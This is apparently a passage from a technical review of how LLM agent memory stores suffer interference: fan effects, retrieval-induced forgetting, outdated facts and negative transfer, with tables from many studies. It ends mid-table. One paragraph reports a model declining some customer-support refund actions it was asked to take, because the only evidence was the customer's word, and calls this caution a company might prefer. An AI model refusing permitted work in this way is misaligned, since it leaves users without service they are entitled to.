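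Memory agents also create many of the competing records themselves. AtomMem and Mem-α could insert, modify or delete records, but insertions made up 87.6% of AtomMem's operations and 65.9% of Mem-α's. Many revisions changed only a detail, and the agents often stored the new version as another record instead of updating the old one.

### The fan effect in retrievers and models

Researchers have repeated John Anderson's fan experiments on search systems and language models. In *The Interference Gap*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) varied the number of places linked to each person and compared 112 human participants with three search systems.

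| Places linked to the person | People | Dense Passage Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.2% | 94.1% |
| 2 | 82.4% | 76.3% |
| 4 | 71.8% | 58.2% |
| 8 | not tested | 44.7% |

Guo, Wu and Yiu conclude that people resist interference better than ordinary dense retrieval, and about as well as HippoRAG, a search system that links facts in a graph. But the comparison is weak, because people saw a whole sentence and judged whether they had studied it, while the search systems had to rank one particular sentence first. The paper also describes the query as just the person's name, which can't identify one of eight sentences about that person. Guessing among the eight would succeed 12.5% of the time, so for the systems to score higher, the query or the choice of target must have contained other information.

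The conclusion depends on fitted slopes, which do not match the accuracies either. Under the paper's formula, the slope for dense retrieval implies an accuracy of about 81% with eight places, but the reported accuracy is 44.7%. The drop in accuracy is believable, but the paper does not establish the size of the human advantage.

HippoRAG's apparent resistance did not carry over to *MINTEVAL*. When Lee and colleagues questioned the systems after every five facts in the simple stories, HippoRAG's accuracy fell from 78% with up to 10 facts to 6% with more than 80. This drop is hard to reconcile with its scores at the end of the same stories, which ranged from 33% to 80% across question types.

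Language models can show a fan effect even when all the facts are in the context window. *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect* (Roberts, Moore and colleagues, 2024) tested two small models, Mistral and SOLAR, on a list of 26 sentences about people and places. When a person-place pair was absent from the list, the models were less sure of its absence if the person appeared in several sentences. There was no reliable effect for pairs that were present. Roberts and colleagues caution that the effect may be too weak to cause recall errors.

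In a larger test with GPT-4.1, the effect did cause errors. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, used invented names for objects and locations and linked each name to between 1 and 20 others. The model then judged whether it had seen each of 1,960 pairs. Half were original pairs, and the rest recombined names from different pairs.

GPT-4.1 recognised 97.0% of the real pairs when each name had one link and 98.8% when each had 20. Over the same range, its false alarm rate on recombined pairs rose from 16.9% to 52.5%. The extra links therefore made false combinations look familiar without hiding the true facts.

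This differs from ACT-R, in which each added link weakens the true fact. It fits better with global-matching theories, in which a pair feels more familiar the more similar it is overall to everything studied, so a false pair of two common names feels very familiar. Some human experiments show the same pattern. In one from 1983, false alarms rose from 9% with one link to 22% with four, while recognition of real pairs did not clearly fall. In another study, both got worse.

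All the questions stayed in the context during the test, and false alarms rose from 12.7% early on to 64.9% at the end. Names with many links also appeared in many earlier false questions, so the test itself may have made them more familiar. The deployment agent might accept "reporting deploys to dogwood" because both names appear in many notes. It would then be wrong about which facts belong together, and removing outdated notes would not necessarily prevent that.

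### Where cue overload fits

BM25 has a close counterpart to human cue overload. In the version that the trained program used, the weight of a word found in $m$ of $N$ records is

$$\text{IDF}=\ln(N+1)-\ln(m+0.5)$$

Apart from the added constants, a word's weight falls with the logarithm of the number of records that contain it, as a link's strength does in ACT-R. In a store of 100 records, the weight of "billing" drops from 3.1 when 4 records contain it to 0.9 when 40 do. Retrieval for a question about billing then depends more on the question's other words. But the drop applies to every record containing "billing", so it does not by itself rank cedar above dogwood when their wording is the same.

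In a dense search, the term "cue overload" only loosely describes how records compete in the ranking. Adding a thousand notes doesn't change how similar the dogwood record is to the question. The record drops out only if at least $k$ others score higher, and a large enough $k$ would bring it back. Human cue overload more closely resembles what happens after retrieval, when each additional match can reduce the share of the model's attention that the target receives.

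Developers sometimes use the psychological terms even more broadly. *Cognitive Agent Compilation for Explicit Problem Solver Modeling* (2026) uses "fan effect" to describe an agent's search increasingly failing to return newly added records as its knowledge base grew. The experiment had to stop at the 28th problem. In several cases, though, the search returned entirely irrelevant knowledge, which seems more like a poor match between the query and the records than too many records matching the query.

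Average similarity across a whole memory store may not warn that the store is becoming overloaded. In *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026) tested this measure on 805 saved stores from 13 memory methods. It gave no advance notice of falling accuracy, although only seven series of stores allowed a direct comparison. With a looser definition of decline, the distance from each record to its nearest neighbour changed about 50 writes before the decline, but so did the number of records.

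Gupta and colleagues then tried their warning programs on new runs of up to 5,000 tasks. For stores of limited size that never collapsed, 56.9% of the programs' decisions were false alarms. The only collapse came from an agent that put its entire store into every prompt, and it began when the store outgrew GPT-5.4-mini's limit of 272,000 tokens. The programs detected the collapse in 18% of their decisions, while counting the tokens would have predicted it.

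## Whether retrieving one memory makes others harder to reach

So far, competing memories have interfered just by being in the prompt or the store. Prediction 7 is about whether retrieving one memory makes others harder to reach. For example, if the billing agent looks up the dogwood note before every release for a month, the birch note might become harder to find than if the agent had never looked up anything about billing.

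In humans, retrieving one memory makes others harder to reach, at least for a while. Retrieval doesn't have this effect in an ordinary agent memory store, though some developers have built stores in which use changes what the agent can find later.

### Three phases and three kinds of word

*Remembering Can Cause Forgetting* (Anderson, Bjork and Bjork, 1994) reported three experiments whose design most later studies have copied. (This is Michael Anderson, not the John Anderson who found the fan effect.) People study words from eight categories, in pairs such as fruit–orange and fruit–banana. They then practice by repeatedly recalling half of the words from half of the categories, with hints such as "fruit–or". After a delay, they see the category names and try to recall all the words they studied.

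Participants have then practised a quarter of the words, such as orange. Another quarter, such as banana, are unpractised but share a category with practised words. The remaining half are controls, which come from categories with no practised words.

People usually recall orange better than the controls because they practised it. They recall banana worse than the controls, although they studied both equally and practised neither. The gap between banana and the controls is called retrieval-induced forgetting. Comparing banana with orange would not measure it, because that difference also includes the benefit of practising orange.

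*Retrieval-induced remembering and forgetting* (Bäuml and Kliegl, 2025) reviews studies that found the same effect with text passages and with memories from people's own lives. The effect is about as large after 20 minutes as after a few minutes, but many studies that waited 24 hours found none. It disappears if people do a second task while practising, even though the practised words still benefit. It also disappears if they look for similarities between the practised and unpractised words beforehand, which fits the earlier finding that old and new values interfere less when people combine them in one memory.

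### Suppressed or crowded out

Psychologists have two main explanations for why retrieving one memory can make another harder to reach, and *Inhibitory Processes* (Bäuml, 2008) illustrates both with an expired computer password. According to the blocking account, the new password has become so strong that it comes to mind first and blocks the old one, which is no weaker than before. According to the inhibition account, the old password came to mind while the person was trying to recall the new one, and setting it aside weakened it.

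The two accounts predict different results when people can recall a word without its category name, or when they review some of the words without recalling them.

| Test | Blocking predicts | Inhibition predicts | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall banana from a new cue, "yellow" | No forgetting | Forgetting | Forgetting |
| Recognise banana when it appears | Little or no forgetting | Forgetting | Forgetting |
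| Decide whether "banana" is a real word | No delay | Slower answers | Slower answers |
| Reread "fruit–orange" instead of recalling it | Forgetting of banana | No forgetting | No forgetting |

These results favour inhibition, but blocking also seems to contribute. In a harder version of the rereading test, people saw a word such as "ball" and had to name its category, "round", without a hint. Afterwards, they were worse at recalling the other words in the category, but no worse at recognising them. Blocking would produce this pattern, because a recognition test shows the word itself, so other memories can't get in the way of recalling it.

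An engineer could run a similar check on an agent by searching for the birch note with a query that doesn't match the other notes. The search should find birch if those notes are outranking it, but if the software has lowered birch's own score, the note will be harder to find with every query that should retrieve it.

### When recalling some words helps the others

The effect also depends on when people practise. In experiments by Kriechbaum and Bäuml, people who practised some words two minutes after studying the list recalled the rest worse. Practice after 8 to 14 minutes made little difference, but practice after 20 minutes improved recall of the rest. Practice seven days after study still helped, though no longer enough to undo all the forgetting since the list was studied.

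The usual explanation is that recalling one word brings back some of the situation in which the person learned it, and this reminds them of the other words. Soon after study, that situation has hardly changed, so there is little to bring back.

Most of these experiments used unrelated words or passages of prose. Wirth and Bäuml instead had people study words with their category names, then showed the names again during recall 15 minutes later. Even after this delay, recalling some words made the others harder to recall, as it does right after study. Questions to an agent usually contain the shared cue too, in this case "billing", so the benefit of waiting doesn't reliably predict how retrieving one billing note would affect the others.

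### Reading a fixed index changes nothing

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) gives a general formula for the score of a memory $m_i$ when the agent searches with a query $q$:

$$\text{Score}(q,m_i)=w_i(t)\cdot\cos(v_q,v_i)$$

The cosine measures how close the embeddings $v_q$ and $v_i$ are. The weight $w_i(t)$ lies between 0 and 1 and can change over time, but conventional stores leave it at 1 for every memory.

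With the weights fixed, the score depends only on the question and the note. Looking up dogwood repeatedly changes neither the birch note nor the next question about it, so birch keeps the same score and rank. BM25 scores stay the same too, because the word counts they use change only when the store's contents do. This shows, without an experiment, that Prediction 7 fails for any store with a fixed index.

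Green and Kittur (2006) ran into the same limit when they simulated human memory in *Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*. Their starting model stores each memory as a list of numbers and finds it by similarity, much as dense retrieval does. It reproduced forgetting over time and the benefits of practice, but not retrieval-induced forgetting. To reproduce that, they had to add a running record of recent competitors and lower the score of anything that resembled them.

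When the similarity between the practised and unpractised items was 0.20, practice in the modified model left the unpractised item about 0.125 less retrievable than the controls, on a scale from 0 to 1. At a similarity of 0.47, the effect almost vanished, because the two items shared many of the features that practice strengthens. If an agent's memory worked this way, notes that differ only in a server's name might be too alike for retrieving one to make the others much harder to reach.

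Even when the index is fixed, using a memory can indirectly make others harder to reach by adding text. An agent that saves a note after each release to cedar will accumulate notes about cedar, and these can crowd out other notes, as repeated old values did in the travel-planning test. Within a session, earlier questions and answers stay in the context window, so values the agent has looked up appear there more than once. A proper test of prediction 7 would have to remove this added text.

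### Memories that gain strength with use

Some systems do change the weights. Hu, Su and colleagues (2026) mention two early examples in *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents*. MemoryBank adjusts a memory's strength when the agent recalls it, and Generative Agents, which simulates people's everyday behaviour, records when each memory was last used.

If recall raises a memory's score, looking up dogwood raises dogwood's score but doesn't change birch's. Birch becomes harder to find only for queries that also match dogwood, as in blocking.

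Favoring notes that have been retrieved often helps as long as the agent has been using the right note. But if an agent deployed to a server called cedar all summer and has to switch to one called dogwood in October, it will have retrieved its cedar note many times and never retrieved its dogwood note. The dogwood note will be harder to find the more the agent relied on cedar.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *MOOM*, also penalise near misses, an idea they took from the research on inhibition. MOOM manages memories of long role-playing chats. In each round of dialogue, it retrieves 18 memories, treats the top nine as relevant and treats the next nine as interference. Every memory also has an importance score. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is

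$$S=\frac{\alpha}{e^{\gamma(r_c-b)}+1}+\beta\sum_{r}\frac{1}{r_c-r}$$

Here $r_c$ is the current round, $b$ is the round in which the memory was created, and the sum covers each earlier round $r$ in which the memory reached the top nine. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1, $\beta$ to 0.9 and $\gamma$ to 1, so recent use counts for much more than recent creation. The software then halves the scores of the nine runners-up and keeps only the higher-scoring memories.

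For example, a memory that reached the top nine once, two rounds ago, scores about 0.45. If it ranks tenth this time, its score drops to about 0.225, the same score as a memory last used four rounds ago.

The halving doesn't build up, because the software recalculates the scores in the next round. But a memory dropped because its score was halved does not come back, whereas in people the effect has often gone by the next day.

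Chen and colleagues tested the scheme on 28 Chinese dialogues averaging 600 turns. It did better than forgetting by age alone, and a limited store beat an unlimited one on multiple-choice questions about the dialogues. These overall results don't show how often the halving removed a memory needed to answer a later question.

Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026), in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, tested whether ranking memories by a decaying weight improves search. Their system breaks a conversation into short facts, each with a weight that starts at 1 and decays with every turn. Retrieving a fact resets its weight to 1 and slows its later decay. If the agent never retrieves an ordinary fact, its weight falls below 0.1 after 46 turns and the fact moves to an archive. After ten retrievals, the same fact would last 206 turns.

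When the ranking took the weight into account, the share of questions whose answers the search could reach fell by 5.3 percentage points. Edogun and colleagues report no significance test for this drop, but they turned the feature off by default. A likely reason for the drop is that people often ask about things that have not come up for a long time.

The weight may still have an indirect effect. The search also covers the archive, but it combines up to five ranked lists, and two of them come from the working store, so they no longer include a fact once it is archived.

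The main result of Edogun and colleagues' study concerns question-answering accuracy, not whether retrieving one memory makes others harder to reach. The system answered 71.4% of 1,539 questions correctly, compared with 64.6% for a search of the original transcript. Including a fifth type of question cut the lead to 2.0 points, which could be chance. This comparison can't show whether reinforcement during the test helps, because the researchers made the stores read-only. Otherwise, the system would have answered question 900 from a store that the previous 899 questions had altered.

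### Penalising what keeps coming up

Hu and colleagues do the reverse of rewarding use. Their method, Adaptive Memory Index Evolution (AMIE), lowers the scores of records that keep appearing in search results, without changing the stored text. Each record has a count $n$, which the software converts into a penalty $u$:

$$u=\frac{n}{n+\kappa}$$

$$\text{score}=\text{similarity}\times(1-\lambda u)$$

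The penalty reaches one half when $n$ equals $\kappa$, and $\lambda$ limits how much of its score a record can lose.

Suppose the question about billing has a similarity of 0.80 to the cedar note and 0.70 to the dogwood note, with $\kappa=2$ and $\lambda=0.3$. The search keeps returning cedar but has not yet returned dogwood.

| Count for cedar, $n$ | Penalty, $u$ | Cedar's score | Dogwood's score |
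|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

Dogwood moves ahead at the second count, although nothing about its own record has changed.

The simplest version of AMIE adds one to the count of every record the original search returns, whether or not the record was useful. If dogwood also reaches a count of four, its score falls to 0.56 and cedar is ahead again. This roughly reverses the human effect, because records the search returns become harder to find and those it leaves out become easier to find.

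The full version is closer to the inhibition account. A small language model reads the query and the results, and only the records it classifies as irrelevant gain a count. It learned this from the judgments of a larger model, GPT-5.6-Sol.

Hu and colleagues added AMIE to five memory systems and tested each on three sets of questions. The full version of AMIE improved the final answers in all 15 comparisons, by 0.70 to 3.37 points. The researchers give confidence intervals for only two of these gains, both on LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations that also supplied the training examples.

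Simple counting, which needs no model, also improved all five systems on LoCoMo. But it made three of the five worse on GroupMem, which uses workplace messages, and at least three worse on MemBench, which uses personal histories. These losses were about one point or less.

Another experiment shows why counting is risky. Hu and colleagues used the answer key for 1,527 LoCoMo questions to choose which records to penalise. Without penalties, BM25 put 51.9% of the necessary evidence in its top ten results. Giving each competing record in the top ten a count of 32 raised this share to 57.3% without worsening the results for any question. When the evidence itself received the same count, the share fell by 29.9 points, more than five times the gain from the correct penalties.

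In normal use, counting penalises both kinds of record, and the net gain was only 1.5 points. Among questions where the search had returned several of the competitors before, the gain was 5.3 points if the evidence had never come up. If it had come up ten or more times, counting led to a loss of 4.2 points, though only 46 questions fell into this group. The billing agent needs dogwood at every release, so simple counting would penalise it every time.

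The benefit of counting also depends on how an agent stores its memories. When Hu and colleagues added ten copies of each conversation to that conversation's store, counting lowered recall by 1.2 points, because the competing memories were now copies of the evidence. When each record held a whole session instead of a single message, the benefit almost disappeared. An agent that keeps long notes, or saves a near-copy at every revision, would therefore gain little from counting.

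Another result comes close to testing prediction 7. Hu and colleagues took 1,504 pairs of consecutive questions and penalised the records competing with the evidence for the first question. The search then found 2.0 to 5.3 points more of the evidence for the first question, but 0.2 to 1.0 points less for the second. The inhibition account would predict this loss, but the researchers applied the penalties themselves, so the result doesn't show that retrieval alone would cause it. The method in *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) avoids the loss by suppressing a record for one answer only.

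### The experiment that would settle it

No published study appears to have taken an agent through all three phases of the human experiment, although researchers in the field know about the human finding. Chen and colleagues cite the 1994 study, as does *Continuum Memory Architectures for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

For the study phase, the experimenters could fill a store with eight records about each of 16 services and the customers it handles. One might read "Billing handles Hartley Foods, a bakery in Leeds". All the records should be true and current, so that no error can come from confusing old values with new ones. Each should also include a detail that appears in no other record, such as the bakery in Leeds.

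In the practice phase, the agent would answer questions such as "Which bakery does billing handle?" three times each, covering half of the records for half of the services. This gives 32 practised records, 32 unpractised records about the same services, and 64 controls. The experimenters should repeat the test with different services and records in each group, so that the controls are not easier by accident.

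In the final test, the agent would answer one question about each record. Every question should start with an empty context window and a fresh copy of the store as it stood after practice, so that one question can't affect the next. The main measure is how much less often the agent finds unpractised records than controls. The experimenters should also note each record's rank and whether the model answered correctly once it had the record.

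The search must be hard enough for the agent to miss some of the controls, or a loss would not show up. If it finds about half of them, and the questions are independent, roughly 40 repetitions would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap.

The result should depend on how the memory works:

| Type of memory | Expected result for unpractised records, compared with controls |
|---|---|
| Fixed index, no new notes | No difference |
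| Fixed index, with a new note after each answer | Worse if the new notes crowd the results |
| Scores that rise with use | Worse when the question names the service |
| Lasting penalty for near misses | Worse for records that nearly made the results during practice |
| Penalty for every returned record | Worse for records that the search returned during practice |

Two variations would help explain any gap. In one, the software would put the practised records into the prompt without a search, like rereading in the human experiments. If the gap is just as large, searching is not the cause. In the other, the final questions would leave out the service's name, as in "Who handles the bakery in Leeds?", which is equivalent to cueing banana with "yellow". If the gap remains, that would suggest that the unpractised records have lost some of their own score, while its disappearance would suggest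 that the practised records were blocking them.

The experimenters could also repeat the final test after several hundred unrelated tasks. A stored penalty stays until the software reduces it, so it could last for months. Hu and colleagues found that simple counting worked better when old counts gradually faded.

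## Acting on a fact that is no longer true

In most of the tests so far, a model had to report a value. An agent has to act on the value, often without being told that the value has changed.

In explicit invalidation, a later record gives the new value, as the October note about dogwood does. In implicit invalidation, new evidence makes an old record false without mentioning it, as the closure of the Frankfurt data centre would. After an unannounced move, like the one to elm, the agent has no evidence of the change.

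### When the new value is in the prompt

Retrieval can favor an outdated fact even when the change is explicit. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) stores every version of 892 real facts that changed over a decade, such as which team a cyclist rides for. For questions about the current value, dense retrieval ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time.

Old versions of a fact can lower an agent's accuracy even when the current version comes first. Murshed compared two memory stores that returned the same top record for every question and differed only in whether they also returned old versions. With no dates in the prompt, the old versions lowered accuracy by 29.5 points for one model and 65.6 for another.

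Besides swapping in obsolete statements, Poikarayil and colleagues varied how many statements the search returned. When the number rose from about 4 to about 34, Qwen2.5-7B's score on 100 questions fell from 45 to 32, although the search always returned the newest statement. They see this as a failure to resolve conflicts, since most of the errors were on the 74 questions that had an obsolete answer. But the number of correct answers fell by 10 on those 74 questions and by 3 on the other 26, which is nearly the same rate. The longer list seems to make questions harder in general, in addition to the interference from obsolete statements.

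### Which note a model believes

In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 on small decisions, such as which room to book for a meeting. Each decision had three options, and a stored note favoured an outdated one. In some versions, the prompt also gave the current value, either in a second note or as an entry from an authoritative source such as a calendar. The table shows the percentage of decisions in which the models followed the outdated note.

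| What the prompt contained | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated note only | 92 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Outdated note and current note | 50 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| Outdated note and authoritative entry | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with the outdated note made to look newer | 63 | 72 | 93 | 100 |

The result in the first row is less serious than it looks. The model has to pick, for example, one of three airlines, and its only evidence favours the wrong one, so following the note is sensible. The larger models are no more gullible here than the small ones, since nothing in their evidence suggests the note is wrong.

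The larger models are better at using clues to settle a conflict in the prompt, which makes them easier to mislead with a false clue. Hu and Ramachandran varied four features of the outdated note independently. Dating it later than the authoritative entry raised reliance on it by 26 and 15 points in the two smaller models, and by 52 and 56 points in the two larger ones. A difference of one day was enough to have an effect. A separate test confirmed that the larger models read the dates correctly. Hu and Ramachandran suggest that a false date affects these models more because they read dates more accurately, but did not isolate the cause.

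Removing the label that identified the outdated text as notes raised reliance on it by 23 to 39 points, with no clear trend by size. An official-sounding source raised reliance by only 11 to 14 points.

It is debatable whether following the newer-looking note is a mistake. A person might also trust a note written the day after a calendar entry, and this counts as an error only because the test defines the calendar as authoritative. The calendar was just text in the prompt, so the model could not check it again. Still, if the billing agent logged a mistaken release to birch, it would create a misleading date itself.

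The problem also occurs with documents. The smallest model followed the same false statement 62% of the time when Hu and Ramachandran presented it as a document and 31% of the time when they presented it as a memory. The 8B model showed no clear difference between the two.

### From the note to the tool call

*When Does Memory Help?* measures how agents use their memories in simulated customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In the hardest tasks, a user settles on a value, such as a refund amount, in one session and changes it in a second. In a third session, the agent has to act on the latest value. It succeeds only if its tool calls leave the simulated world in the right state.

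Three models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) were each tested with several kinds of memory. With a full transcript of the earlier sessions, they always succeeded. With a store of facts that overwrites old values, they succeeded 70% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of work. With dense retrieval, they succeeded 30% to 95% of the time. Repeating one test of GPT-4.1-mini with newly generated tasks gave success rates of 45%, 90% and 75%, so a single run is weak evidence of how reliable such an agent is.

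The transcripts also contained the old values, so an old value in the prompt does not by itself cause the error. But the transcripts kept the sessions in order, while the search returned old and new values together without showing which came later.

This probably explains many of the cases in which the agent had the latest value in its search results but did not act on it (45% in one set of trials). In the trial records, agents averaged the two values, asked the user, or picked the old one. The true rate may be somewhat lower than 45%. A person checked 100 episodes and found 7 errors in the automatic scoring, all of them cases where it had missed a value that the agent did use, usually in a different format.

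The experimenters also planted outdated records in the customer support tasks. At the higher of two rates, this lowered success by 25 points for a hybrid memory that combined dense retrieval with the fact store. No other memory had a statistically significant drop after correction for multiple comparisons. Even without planted records, the hybrid did worse on changed facts than the fact store alone in the first round of tests, because dense retrieval returned values that the fact store had overwritten.

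An agent can also fail a task through reasonable caution. Claude Opus 4.8, given full transcripts, completed only 75% of the hardest customer support tasks. It quoted the right amounts but declined to act on some of them because the only evidence for the change was what the customer had said. These refusals count as failures in the test, though a company might well prefer them.

### Old notes against a visible map

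Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, tested agents that could see when a note was wrong. The agent had to cross an 8-by-8 grid of ice without stepping into a hole, and its memory held one note per square saying whether that square was safe. The experimenters then turned some ice into holes and some holes into ice, which made about nine of the 64 notes false. The prompt listed the current state of the whole grid.

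In one condition, the model first compared the notes with the current grid, ten notes at a time, and the software removed any the model judged outdated. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in a hole, based on 250 games per figure.

| Model | All 64 notes | Outdated notes filtered out | No notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.4 | 31.6 | 28.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6 | 31.2 | 30.0 |
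| GLM-5.1 | 21.6 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |

About nine false notes out of 64 more than doubled GPT-4o's death rate. The false notes seem to have led it straight into the holes, since its fatal games lasted 8.5 steps on average, compared with 14.5 for successful crossings.

No model was safer with filtered notes than with none. Since the agent could see the whole grid, a note could only be redundant or wrong. The billing agent cannot see its whole environment, so wiping its memory would not help.

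Even with filtering, GPT-4o still died in nearly a third of its games. Perfect filtering, which used the game's own record of what had changed, did not measurably raise its success rate. GPT-4o also died in 28% of games when it had no notes, so most of the remaining deaths probably come from how it plays rather than from its notes.

A filter like this depends on the model seeing the current situation correctly. When Sun and Zhang showed the grid as an image, GLM-5.1 flagged 4.5% of the notes that called a hole safe and 5.0% of the notes that correctly called ice safe, so it was apparently judging the notes without using the image.

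### Changes that nobody states

The grid contradicted each false note directly, but in *STALE* the agent has to infer the contradiction. Each of its 400 scenarios places two remarks in a chat history of about 150,000 tokens. The first establishes a fact about the user, and the second implies that it is no longer true.

In half of the scenarios, both remarks concern the same thing. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In the other half, the change affects the old fact indirectly. For instance, a user who cycles to work every day later complains about six more weeks in a leg cast.

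Each scenario has three questions, 1,200 in all:

- State resolution asks about the old fact directly. Does the user still cycle to work?
- Premise resistance takes the old fact for granted, for example by asking for a new scenic route for the user's ride to the office.
- Implicit policy adaptation asks for help without mentioning either remark. What is the best way for me to get to the office tomorrow?

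Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the existing systems, with 55.2% overall. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. Four of the five memory systems tested scored below 9%, about what their shared underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, scored without them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Gemini 3.1 Pro and for CUPMem, a prototype fix by the same research team.

| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct change | Gemini 3.1 Pro, indirect change | CUPMem, direct change | CUPMem, indirect change |
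|---|---|---|---|---|
| State resolution | 92 | 69 | 91 | 89 |
| Premise resistance | 30 | 14 | 78 | 75 |
| Implicit policy adaptation | 71 | 55 | 32 | 43 |

The premise questions may be too strict. The request for a cycling route comes after the remark about the cast, so a model could take it as a sign that the leg has healed. Without the premise questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro would average 72%. Some of the indirect changes are also doubtful. In one scenario, the assistant is supposed to conclude from a remark about dry heat and a scorpion in a boot that the user no longer lives in Portland, but someone on holiday could just as well say the same thing.

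The systems often retrieved the new remark and still answered wrongly. LightMem, the best of the five memory systems, retrieved it for 77.5% of the state resolution questions but answered 56.1% of those wrongly. For premise questions, it answered wrongly in 99.0% of the cases where it had retrieved the remark. In one scenario, the model correctly answered that a user had moved from Seattle to Austin, but gave advice about Seattle neighbourhoods when another question assumed that the user still lived in Seattle.

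LightMem could also have fixed the problem earlier, when it stored the new remark. The old record was among the three closest matches 60.5% of the time, but LightMem classified only 3.3% of those records as needing an update.

Models that read the whole history don't seem to connect the two remarks either. In two Qwen3.5 models, attention from the later session to the earlier one was barely higher than attention to an unrelated session next to it. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that a model gathers the information it needs only when it reaches the question.

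### Working out the consequences

CUPMem tries to identify outdated facts as soon as new information arrives. It sorts facts about the user into ten areas of life, such as health and mobility, or routine and transport. When a user mentions wearing a cast, for example, the software records a change in health and predicts which other areas it could affect. A language model then decides whether each older record in those areas still holds, has a replacement, or is no longer safe to rely on. Records that fail this check stay in the store as history, but the agent can't base an answer on them.

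This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. But the method depends on a fixed list of areas of a person's life. A billing agent would need a different list, with an entry linking servers to data centres. *PACMI* also carries a change from one record to the records that depend on it, but it takes the links between them as given.

CUPMem was weakest at planning. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, suggest that this is because a plan can depend on an old fact without stating it. For example, a list of things to do in Seattle this weekend doesn't mention that the user lives there. When they had GPT-5.5 check draft answers for outdated assumptions, it found them in 88% of answers to direct questions and 100% of answers to premise questions, but only 38% of plans.

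Their own repair therefore also starts by listing what has changed about the user, then checks the draft against each change. On STALE, this raised the overall score from 39.5% with retrieval alone to 73.6%, well above Gemini 3.1 Pro's result. But it also rewrote 80% of answers to questions that involved no conflict, mostly to ask the user to confirm something. A version that made only corrections rewrote 3% of those answers and still scored 72.3% overall.

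### Interference, missing inference and missing evidence

Interference theory covers cases where someone has learned the right answer but a similar memory gets in the way. Only some of the failures above fit this description.

| Failure | Main cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B gives an obsolete value with the newer one beside it | Interference | It answered all 74 questions correctly when an unrelated statement took the obsolete one's place |
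| GPT-4o steps into a hole that a note calls safe | Mostly interference | Filtering out false notes cut deaths by 43 points, but it also died without notes |
| An agent has the latest refund amount and uses the old one | Interference, made worse by missing evidence | The search results did not show which value came last |
| Qwen3-8B follows an old note with a later date | False evidence | The model applies a reasonable rule to a wrong date |
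| An assistant suggests cycling to someone with a leg in a cast | Missing inference | Neither remark mentions the other |
| An agent deploys to dogwood after an unannounced move | Missing evidence | No record in the store names elm |

The third row resembles Underwood's account, in which people remember both words but lose track of which came last. The last three rows have no counterpart in the word-pair experiments, where the experimenters showed people every new pair and did not give them false dates.

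Missing inference may not fully explain the cycling example. Sun and He also tested 120 questions about changed preferences with a store that stated each change outright, so the model had nothing to infer. The draft answers still reflected the current preference only 30.8% of the time, and the old one 29%. Stating a change is therefore not enough to make a model act on it reliably. Repeating the test with the old preferences removed from the store would show how many of these errors come from interference and how many from the model not using the record at all.

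Missing evidence calls for a different response, because an agent can't discover that billing has moved to elm just by reasoning about its memory store. The evidence may exist but have gone to someone else. *TRACE* (2026) tests this case with STALE's indirect changes. An agent learns the old fact and leaves its team, the other agents continue through the remaining sessions, and the first agent must answer the questions when it returns. An agent that was absent when its operators withdrew a rule could keep following it for the same reason.

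If no one can tell the agent that a fact has changed, the age of the record is the only warning. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models take that age into account. In their test conversations, an agent has already looked something up, and after a gap the user asks a question that depends on the result. Human judges decided whether the agent should check again, which is more urgent for a share price than for a published regulation. The models did about as well as guessing (50%) when messages had no timestamps, and none scored above 65% when timestamps were added.

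These models were from 2025, and Cheng and colleagues found that further training on such decisions could help. Until an agent can reliably judge when a record is too old, it is safer for the software to require a check before any action where a mistake would be serious. For the billing agent, that means querying the live system before each release to find out where billing runs.

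## Old solutions and rewritten lessons carried into new tasks

The billing agent can query the live system to find out where billing runs, but not how to carry out a release. To work out how to do a task, many agents save trajectories, which record the actions they took on past tasks and what happened, and retrieve those from similar tasks when a new one arrives. Some also use a model to turn the trajectories into general lessons, such as "restart the service after copying the files".

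Unlike a server name, a stored procedure can mislead an agent while it is still correct. Suppose the agent has released the billing service dozens of times by copying the files and restarting the service. To release the reporting service, it must also pause that service's overnight jobs before the restart. A request to release reporting is worded almost the same as a request to release billing, so the search returns records of billing releases, which are correct for billing but don't include the pause.

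Psychologists call it negative transfer when earlier learning makes a new task harder. Bergström's card sorters, for example, often went back to the old arrangement after the piles had moved.

### The same request with an extra step

*When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) sets up a similar situation in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In some tasks the agent only has to put an object somewhere, while in others it has to clean the object first. The table shows the percentage of cleaning tasks the agent completed, by what it had practised and how it stored the experience.

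| Earlier practice | Full trajectories | Short lessons |
|---|---|---|
| None (no memory) | 54 | 54 |
| 200 cleaning tasks | 80.5 | 65.5 |
| 200 simple tasks, then 200 cleaning tasks | 71.0 | 72.0 |

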